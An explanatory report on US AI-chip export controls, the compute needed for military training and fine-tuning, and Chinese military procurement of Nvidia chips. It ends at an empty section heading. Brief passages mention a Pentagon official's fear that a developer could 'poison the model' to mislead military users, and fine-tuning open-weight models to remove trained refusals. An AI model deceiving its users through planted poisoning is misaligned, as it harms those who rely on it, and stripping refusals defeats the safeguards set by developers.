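# Chip Export Controls and Military AI: Training on Domestic Computers and Detecting It from Outside

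## What do chip export controls restrict, and what does training a model require?

Chip export controls are government rules that forbid companies to sell certain processors, or the machines that make them, to buyers in certain countries without a licence. The United States has applied such rules to artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022, chiefly against China. AI chips are processors for the large parallel calculations that AI models need. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known ones, such as the H100, and the Chinese company Huawei makes a rival line, the Ascend. One aim of the US controls is to slow the use of AI by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

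Chip export controls restrict access to computing power, or compute. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training uses data to compute them. Running the finished model, called inference, is a separate job that usually takes much less compute. A military can do both on computers in its own country, so how much the controls hinder it depends on which chips they keep out and how many chips the work requires.

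### Why the rules cover all of China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls under a 2018 law on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, including those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

Before 2022 BIS relied mostly on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. It added Chinese supercomputing centres to the list in 2015 over suspected nuclear weapons work. Such a list can be evaded, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives examples. Huawei, a listed company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and BIS did not list the new company, so Honor could resume deals with American suppliers. Cadence,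 an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, when the university was already on the list.

For the most advanced technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) replaced this approach with licence requirements for all of China. They covered fast AI chips and computers containing them, certain controlled items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and equipment for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The bureau reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant could show a good reason to grant it.

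BIS based its case for such broad controls on military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the defence sector. Older controls on Americans' activities generally applied only when a person knew that the work served a forbidden military purpose. BIS argued that fusion weakened those controls by making it harder to tell which goods served such purposes. It also cited cases in which chips from Chinese designers had ended up in military programmes. It said the PLA's uses for advanced computing included faster decision-making and logistics, autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

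The argument is sound within limits, since a chip in a university or a cloud company's data centre can serve a military customer without moving. The 2022 rule required a licence for transfers within China as well as exports to it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting even the licensed buyers there, so in practice the barrier is at the border. The rule also affects civilian companies, and some critics say it gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. China had made that a national goal by 2014, well before the controls.

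### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The first rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left the chips' calculating speed for AI unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop designers from avoiding the rule by spreading the same performance over several smaller chips. Nvidia then released the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 is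 some 15 per cent of the H100's. This makes the H20 a poor chip for training, but its fast memory suits it to inference.

In 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all of China. It also restricted more chipmaking tools and added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and an AI chip without it is idle much of the time. Some experts see HBM as the main obstacle to making more of Huawei's Ascend chips.

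In 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In August it approved them in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. It went much further in December, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, and that the government would take 25 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more and faster memory.

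BIS put the new policy into force on 15 January 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS now judges each application from China on its merits instead of presuming denial. The seller must certify that:

- shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has sold of that product for use in the United States;
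- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export;
- the transaction does not breach the separate bans on military users and uses;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

The last two conditions keep H200s from the PLA only if the seller, the buyer and the licensing officer can tell a military customer from a civilian one. BIS described the same problem in 2022.

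Washington approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

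### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can use chips outside China by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or by renting time on someone else's. Buying through a subsidiary has required a licence since November 2023, when BIS extended the requirement to any buyer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Some sellers wondered whether the parent-company requirement had lapsed too, because the scheme had moved it to a different part of the regulations.

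On 31 May 2026, BIS issued a notice that the requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an anonymous memo that had alarmed Washington two days earlier, and a dispute among officials over whether their policy had opened a gap. BIS says it enforced the requirement throughout. The notice did not establish how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore in the meantime.

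Renting remote access to export-controlled chips was legal until last month. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that giving a customer remote use of a computer was not an export, because it transferred no goods, software or technology. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips it could not import.

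The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the agency filed on 16 November and which took effect three days later, closes much of that route. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs one too. In a press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency presents the change as bringing remote use into line with the limits on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US regulations now use for AI, following an executive order.)

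"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one over a network. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

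One further measure exists only on paper. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies in which listed organisations own half or more. It suspended the change that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The position in December 2026 is therefore:

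| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips above the H200 class, to China | Licence required; BIS presumes denial |
| H200-class chips, from the United States to China | Licence required; case-by-case review |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's unit in a third country | Licence required; BIS presumes denial |
| Supplying chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence required; case-by-case review; existing services have until mid-February 2027 to get one |
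| HBM and advanced chipmaking tools, to China | Licence required, with some exceptions |
| Sales to unlisted subsidiaries of listed organisations | Extra restrictions suspended |

The changes listed in BIS's summary of the November rule don't alter the January policy on the H200. Oddly, under the rules in the table, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy chips, but a data centre there that wants to rent it the same chips gets a case-by-case review.

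### How much computation training takes

Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. For language models a simple approximation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives the total:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

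Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The computer then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, or 4 FLOP per parameter. If a model activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

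Llama 3.1 is a convenient example because Meta published the details in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Dividing that amount of computation by the combined speed of the chips gives the training time. No chip sustains its theoretical maximum speed, because it has to wait for data from memory and from other chips. The share of the maximum that it achieves is its utilisation, which Meta reported as 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the 16,384 H100s that Meta used would need 68 days of uninterrupted work. Real runs lose some time to failures and restarts.

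An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself and about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The table applies these assumptions to clusters of different sizes, each running for 90 days.

| H100s | Power | Training compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.08 MW | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 760 (the remote-access limit) | 1 MW | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
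| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 MW | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Analysts often convert different kinds of chips to H100-equivalents in this way so they can add them up. Based on calculating speed alone, an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100, but this understates its value for inference. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the same compute can need less power than the table implies.

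DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on a modest cluster of 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had adapted to the first version of the rules. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main run took less than two months, and by the conversion above the cluster drew under 3 megawatts. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s could do the same work in a little over four months. The remote-access limit thus allows a run of that size, though a Chinese company that stayed below it would be far from the current frontier.

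The leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so the size of their largest runs has to be estimated. The research group Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months. Epoch had earlier found that the compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 would use somewhat more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Data centre construction is consistent with this extrapolation. In late 2025, Epoch expected several sites to pass 1,000 megawatts during 2026.

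### Pretraining, fine-tuning and inference

These figures are mainly for pretraining, the first and usually largest training run, which makes a general model from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or body of data. The same formula applies, but the number of tokens is far smaller. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of specialised text, such as maintenance manuals or intelligence reports, takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one ninety-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1. Sixty-four H100s would finish it in under five hours.

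The later stages of training have grown at the leading companies and now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. xAI presented Grok 4's reinforcement learning as using about as much compute as its pretraining. A military that only wants a model to know military vocabulary and the military's own documents does not need training on that scale.

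It does need a model to start from. Companies including Meta and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it picks up some of the larger model's abilities. In both cases someone else has already done most of the computation.

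Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, since it has no backward pass. A single server with eight H100s can hold the largest Llama 3.1 model if the parameters are stored as 8-bit numbers. Serving one office takes little more than one such server, but serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents day and night can take as many chips as a large training run.

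## Why would a military train models on its own computers?

A military that trains models on its own computers usually wants to keep control of its data, its access to models, how it uses them, or what other states know about it. But companies build the strongest models, and a military can often get the control it wants by running or fine-tuning a company's model on secure machines. Owning computers and building a frontier model are therefore separate decisions. Most of the evidence is American because the United States publishes much more about its choices than China does.

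### Classified data

A model trained on intelligence reports needs the same protection as the reports, because training changes its parameters and it can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data. The model can't go back to a company's ordinary servers, and an officer with clearance for only some of the reports might learn what is in the others by asking it questions. When an analyst only pastes a report into a chat, the model uses the text for its answer but doesn't keep it, because its parameters stay the same.

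Until 2026 the Pentagon allowed language models to be used on classified data but not trained on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan for companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models on this data inside accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials wanted to try the models on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images, so it was not yet clear how much training on classified data would help.

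This is the best reason for training inside a secure military site, but it doesn't determine who should own the chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres accredited for secret intelligence work, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026).

### Wartime access and companies' rules

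Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prohibits their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Until early 2026, Claude was the only model authorised for classified work at the Pentagon. Anthropic made it available on the classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data analysis company, and Amazon's cloud business. Fortune (2026) compares the two to the radios and runways that a warplane needs.

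In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that the military could lose its only supplier, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Michael asked what would happen if a guardrail or a refusal stopped the software during the next operation. He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misled its military users.

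Negotiations failed in February. President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon had a strong reason to build its own model, but it turned from Anthropic to other companies instead. In May it signed agreements with seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's systems, Michael told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the mistake had been to depend on one model. In January the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, had already told its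 officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services (Department of War 2026).

A military that has a model's parameters and a few servers can use fine-tuning to remove many of the refusals a company has trained into the model, which a contract can't do. If the model is open-weight, the military doesn't need a contract. Chinese military researchers adapted an early version of Meta's Llama even though Meta's terms forbade military use, and Meta had no practical way to stop them.

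Data centres can also be physically attacked in wartime. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited those strikes to Congress as a reason to build computing sites on federal land. But a missile does the same damage to a military data centre, so the strikes are better evidence about where to put data centres than about who should own them. A military that loses its training cluster for a month can also keep using the models it has, while losing the computers that run those models disrupts operations immediately. Wartime access is therefore mostly a reason to own computers for inference, in several places.

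### Foreign suppliers

The US military can buy chips, cloud services and models from American companies. Most other militaries have to choose between weaker domestic suppliers and foreign ones that are subject to another government. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Israel is a close American ally, and a rival could expect to lose access more quickly.

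China has similar worries about hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied this. These suspicions don't seem to have deterred the PLA. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips. A chip on a closed network inside China is also much less exposed than a rented one abroad, because its maker can't reach it over the internet.

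Fear of foreign suppliers is therefore a strong reason for a military to train models in its own country, but only a weak reason for the PLA to own the computers, because Chinese cloud companies are also domestic.

### Secrecy about capability

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, even when it can't read the customer's data. From those figures, it can estimate the size of a training run using the arithmetic in the previous section. If the company is foreign, its government may be able to demand those records. A military that wants to hide how advanced or how far behind its models are has reason to keep this information from outsiders.

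It is hard to tell how often secrecy is the deciding reason, because a state that acts on it won't say so. The Pentagon's January strategy has a classified annex on "special initiatives", but Stanley described its planned computing sites in open testimony. Governments sometimes want rivals to know what they can do. Large data centres are also harder to hide, because they need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

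### Why militaries still rely on companies

Stanley told Congress that American frontier AI companies raised over $120 billion in 2025 and that private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion. He concluded that the Pentagon should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it. Under the January strategy, officials must get the newest models to the troops within 30 days of public release. By that standard, a model that a military spent a year training would probably be out of date before it was finished.

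People inside the government notice the difference in quality. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. Part of that gap comes from missing tools, since the official couldn't build AI agents on the Pentagon's platform or connect it to an inbox. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that during the feud with Anthropic, senior NSA officials argued that it would be far harder to find and fix flaws in the Pentagon's own systems without the company's Mythos model.

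Talent is scarce as well. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated who would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that this happens in the United States by 2035. On average they gave a 34 per cent chance to a project led by the US government, meaning that the government acquires the model and decides when training starts and stops, with an uncertainty range of 11 to 61 per cent. Of the 34 points, 14 were for a consortium of laboratories and 9 for a single private contractor. They gave only 4 per cent to a government laboratory building the system itself. The participants mentioned the government's lack of in-house expertise and the difficulty of getting large budgets through Congress.

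Relying on private companies for AI also has drawbacks, which *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes. Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. Palantir now owns the targeting platform that grew out of the programme and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Because the military rents most of its AI, it has limited power to examine the models and data behind decisions about whom to strike. Toh and Mullins want the government to accept the expense of rebuilding its own expertise, above all in handling data, but they would still have it buy commercial technology.

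### How much compute military uses take

The fine-tuning job from the previous section needs 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of specialised text. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, or 1.5 million reports of 500 words each.

Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and finish in about 18 hours. Sixteen is close to the minimum for adjusting every parameter by the usual method. The computer has to store each parameter, the planned change to it and some running averages. This takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The chips fit in two servers and draw about 21 kilowatts. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need fewer chips.

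A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about half of what Epoch AI's growth rate implies for the largest runs of mid-2026, would occupy 100,000 H100s for 290 days. It takes 2.4 million times as much computation as the fine-tuning job.

Most military uses belong near the small end. The table shows how long each would take on those sixteen H100s. The figures for image recognition and translation are illustrations:

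- the image model needs 260 billion operations to process a picture, three times that to learn from it, and sees 100,000 pictures 100 times each;
- the translation model has 3 billion parameters and learns from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

| Work | Compute | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Drone control: a racing controller | up to 10¹⁷ FLOP | under a minute |
| Image recognition: finding vehicles in aerial pictures | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 20 minutes |
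| Planning aid: fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 18 hours |
| Translation: a dedicated model from scratch | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |
| Pretraining a model like DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 years |
| Pretraining at 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years |

The drone figure comes from a controller that researchers at the University of Zurich published in 2023, which beat human champions at drone racing. They trained it in simulation in 50 minutes on one desktop computer, whose graphics chip could do at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time. A combat drone has to do much more than follow a racecourse, and engineers repeat training many times. Sixteen H100s could still run the fine-tuning job a hundred times in about 11 weeks.

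Bresnick likewise notes that many applications of computer vision don't need advanced chips. Fine-tuning a planning aid takes little compute, but its ability to reason about a campaign comes mostly from the pretraining of the underlying model, so the military needs someone to have pretrained that model and made it available. Running planning aids for a whole headquarters also takes more chips.

### What the US government owns and plans

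In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in California switched on an Nvidia machine with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Seck (2026), in *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base*, calls it the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer, but that depends on the measure, since older military supercomputers were built for the high-precision arithmetic of physical simulations. For AI training, the 72 chips are equivalent to about 180 H100s. They could do the fine-tuning job above in under two hours, but the 10²⁷ FLOP run would take them about 440 years.

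Stanley's testimony describes a much larger programme, the AI Arsenal, with sites of three sizes. The H100 figures below use 1.3 kilowatts per chip, as in the previous section, so sites with newer chips would have more compute than these figures indicate.

| Planned site | Power | H100s at that power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centre | 100 MW or more | 77,000 or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
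| Regional centre | 10 MW or more | 7,700 or more | Fine-tuning on regional data, such as local dialects |
| Mobile unit | up to 1 MW | up to 770 | Analysing drone video and signals near the front |

A national centre of the minimum size could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year, so the plan includes enough compute to train something close to a frontier model. A regional centre has hundreds of times as many chips as our fine-tuning job uses and would presumably spend most of its time on inference. Even the largest mobile unit has about as much compute as BIS lets a foreign data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

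Much of this was still a budget request in 2026. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes close to $30 billion for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, according to DefenseScoop. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The two figures may cover different periods or budget lines. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes one line that had no money in the two previous years and depends entirely on a special budget bill. Companies spend far more than any of these sums.

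The Army is offering companies long leases on land at nine bases. It will only consider data centres that have their own power plants, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). The developer must also be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Army would own the land and gain a backup power supply, while the companies would run the computers as commercial data centres.

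The Energy Department, which oversees the design of US nuclear weapons, has more experience with large machines. Its Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory moved to a classified network in 2025 and began running OpenAI's reasoning models, according to the NNSA (2025), the department's nuclear security agency. The government owns Venado, but OpenAI trained the models. HPE and Nvidia are building another machine at Los Alamos for national security work, called Mission, which should start in 2027, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). In October 2025 the department also announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne, a laboratory for mostly civilian science. That many chips would be enough for a frontier pretraining run if the laboratory had the people and data and could dedicate the machine to it for several months.

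### Military-civil fusion in China

The distinction between a military's computers and a company's is less clear in China. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in 2017. Under this policy, the government encourages the armed forces to buy from private companies, asks universities and companies to share research and equipment with the defence sector, and passes military technology to civilian industry. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

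China's supercomputers are the best-documented example. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe machines at the national supercomputing centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou, which also serve universities and companies. In 2021 BIS added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, four of them national centres, and said they were involved in building supercomputers for military use. These machines mostly run simulations, such as those of weapons and weather, and the listings don't show that anyone trains large AI models on them. The PLA has published nothing comparable to Stanley's plan, so outsiders can't say how many AI chips it owns.

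Experts disagree about how well fusion works. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American specialists on the Chinese military, argued in 2021 that it was more an aspiration than a reality, and that US officials exaggerated how easily the PLA could draw on private companies. State-owned arms makers did not much want to share contracts, and many private companies did better in civilian markets. The United States also asks companies to make their best technology available to the military. When Anthropic refused, it lost its government business, but it went to court and kept selling to everyone else. A Chinese company that refused probably could not do the same.

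The PLA may not need much military-civil fusion to get AI models. According to Bresnick, DeepSeek appears repeatedly in the PLA's purchase documents. DeepSeek trains on American chips, and anyone can download its models. A civilian company can do the expensive pretraining, and the PLA can fine-tune the result on a few servers inside its own network. This gives the PLA most of the control that the Pentagon wants, without a frontier training site of its own.

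## What do purchasing records show about the Chinese military's chips and models?

The PLA publishes many of its smaller purchases. A unit posts a tender, or public request for bids, and often names the winner and the price in a later award notice. These documents are the best public evidence of which chips and AI models the Chinese military wants, but weaker evidence of what it owns. They show steady demand for Nvidia chips, mostly in small numbers, and, since late 2024, for Chinese models that can run on closed networks.

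### How researchers use the tenders

*Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned arms makers awarded in 2020, and could identify 97 individual AI chips in them. Nearly all were designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. The report found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei or any other Chinese company. It concluded that blacklisting military buyers would probably not work, because the PLA often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that could get the same chips. It suggested controls based on a chip's technical features, and BIS introduced such controls later that year.

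CSET has since assembled a far larger collection. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the tenders with keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, which also translated them, and read a large share themselves. They counted drones, data storage and virtual-reality equipment as "AI-related", as well as models, so not all of the tenders are for AI systems. Most budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. None of the tenders was for a major weapons system.

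Some of the tenders openly describe sensitive work, such as finding submarines, tracking satellites and producing deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes them to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. Consistent with that explanation, nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reported no state ownership. But if the PLA publishes tenders mainly to find new suppliers, they will under-represent what it gets from existing ones, and a large training cluster from a state-owned contractor might never appear in them.

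### Requests for American chips

Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. He wrote the report for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, and traced 374 companies behind the transactions. More than 540 of the records name a specific chip. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the counts for four Nvidia models:

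| Chip | Records | Status in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal for about a year, until late 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted from the start |
| H800 | 17 | Restricted since late 2023 |

The A100 went on sale in 2020, so some of its records probably predate the controls. The H100 reached customers just as the controls took effect, so its 58 records are better evidence that military buyers kept seeking restricted chips. The A800's 70 records all date from the one year it was legal to sell to China. That is about twice the A100's average rate, so PLA buyers seem to have favored the legal version while it was available.

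The buyers include the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, and the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyber operations and signals intelligence. Some wanted the chips for work other than AI. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit required servers with A100-class chips to run hashcat, a program that guesses passwords.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, CSET, April 2026) describes individual requests in the most detail. It reports hundreds of tenders for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to use with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. The work was electromagnetic and infrared "characterization modeling", which probably means predicting how objects appear on radar and heat sensors.

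The example cluster in the previous section also has sixteen H100s, which is just enough to fine-tune every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model. Running one copy of each model would take only about a sixth of the chips' memory, since the two take up about 204 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek-70B is probably the model that DeepSeek made in January 2025 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model. If so, the laboratory wanted American chips to use an American model that a Chinese company had fine-tuned.

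In July 2025 another buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest weapons modelling as one possible use. The US government had stopped H20 sales to China that spring, but many of the chips were already in the country. A typical server holds eight H20s. Together they calculate only slightly faster than one H100, but their combined 768 gigabytes of memory can hold the full R1 model.

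### Servers on site and rented time

Most of the chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for equipment on the buyer's own premises, as one would expect from units that work with secret data on closed networks.

In one exception, a PLA unit asked in July 2024 for 10 million core hours on an outside supercomputer. A core is one of the calculating units in an ordinary processor. A server with 128 cores provides about 1.1 million core hours a year, so the unit wanted the equivalent of nine such servers for a year. Core hours are the usual measure for simulations, but the supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s, and the A100 was already under export controls.

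The Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the rest of the PLA, awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to rent chip time from Paratera, a commercial computing company. WireScreen points out that military users can send jobs to chips that stay in a civilian data centre, so there is no shipment to stop at the border. The US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies apply to data centres outside China and give American officials little power over one in Beijing.

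Universities with military ties both buy and rent Nvidia chips. Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 purchasing and corporate records for Reuters in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. In January its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months, to fine-tune models and train them with reinforcement learning.

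The two rentals cost 882,700 yuan in total, about an eighth of what sixteen H200s would have cost at the price the university paid in October. At 40 per cent utilisation, sixteen H200s could run the previous section's fine-tuning job about 280 times in seven months. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids, a standard part of aircraft design.

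These universities are not part of the PLA, and their military connections vary widely. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), from a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts at least 56 restricted American-designed chips in university and research-institute contracts between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. One example is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for chips to control a container terminal remotely. The university is linked to the military because it has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence company. Its tender is much weaker evidence of military use than one from a cybersecurity school on the Entity List.

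### Domestic technology

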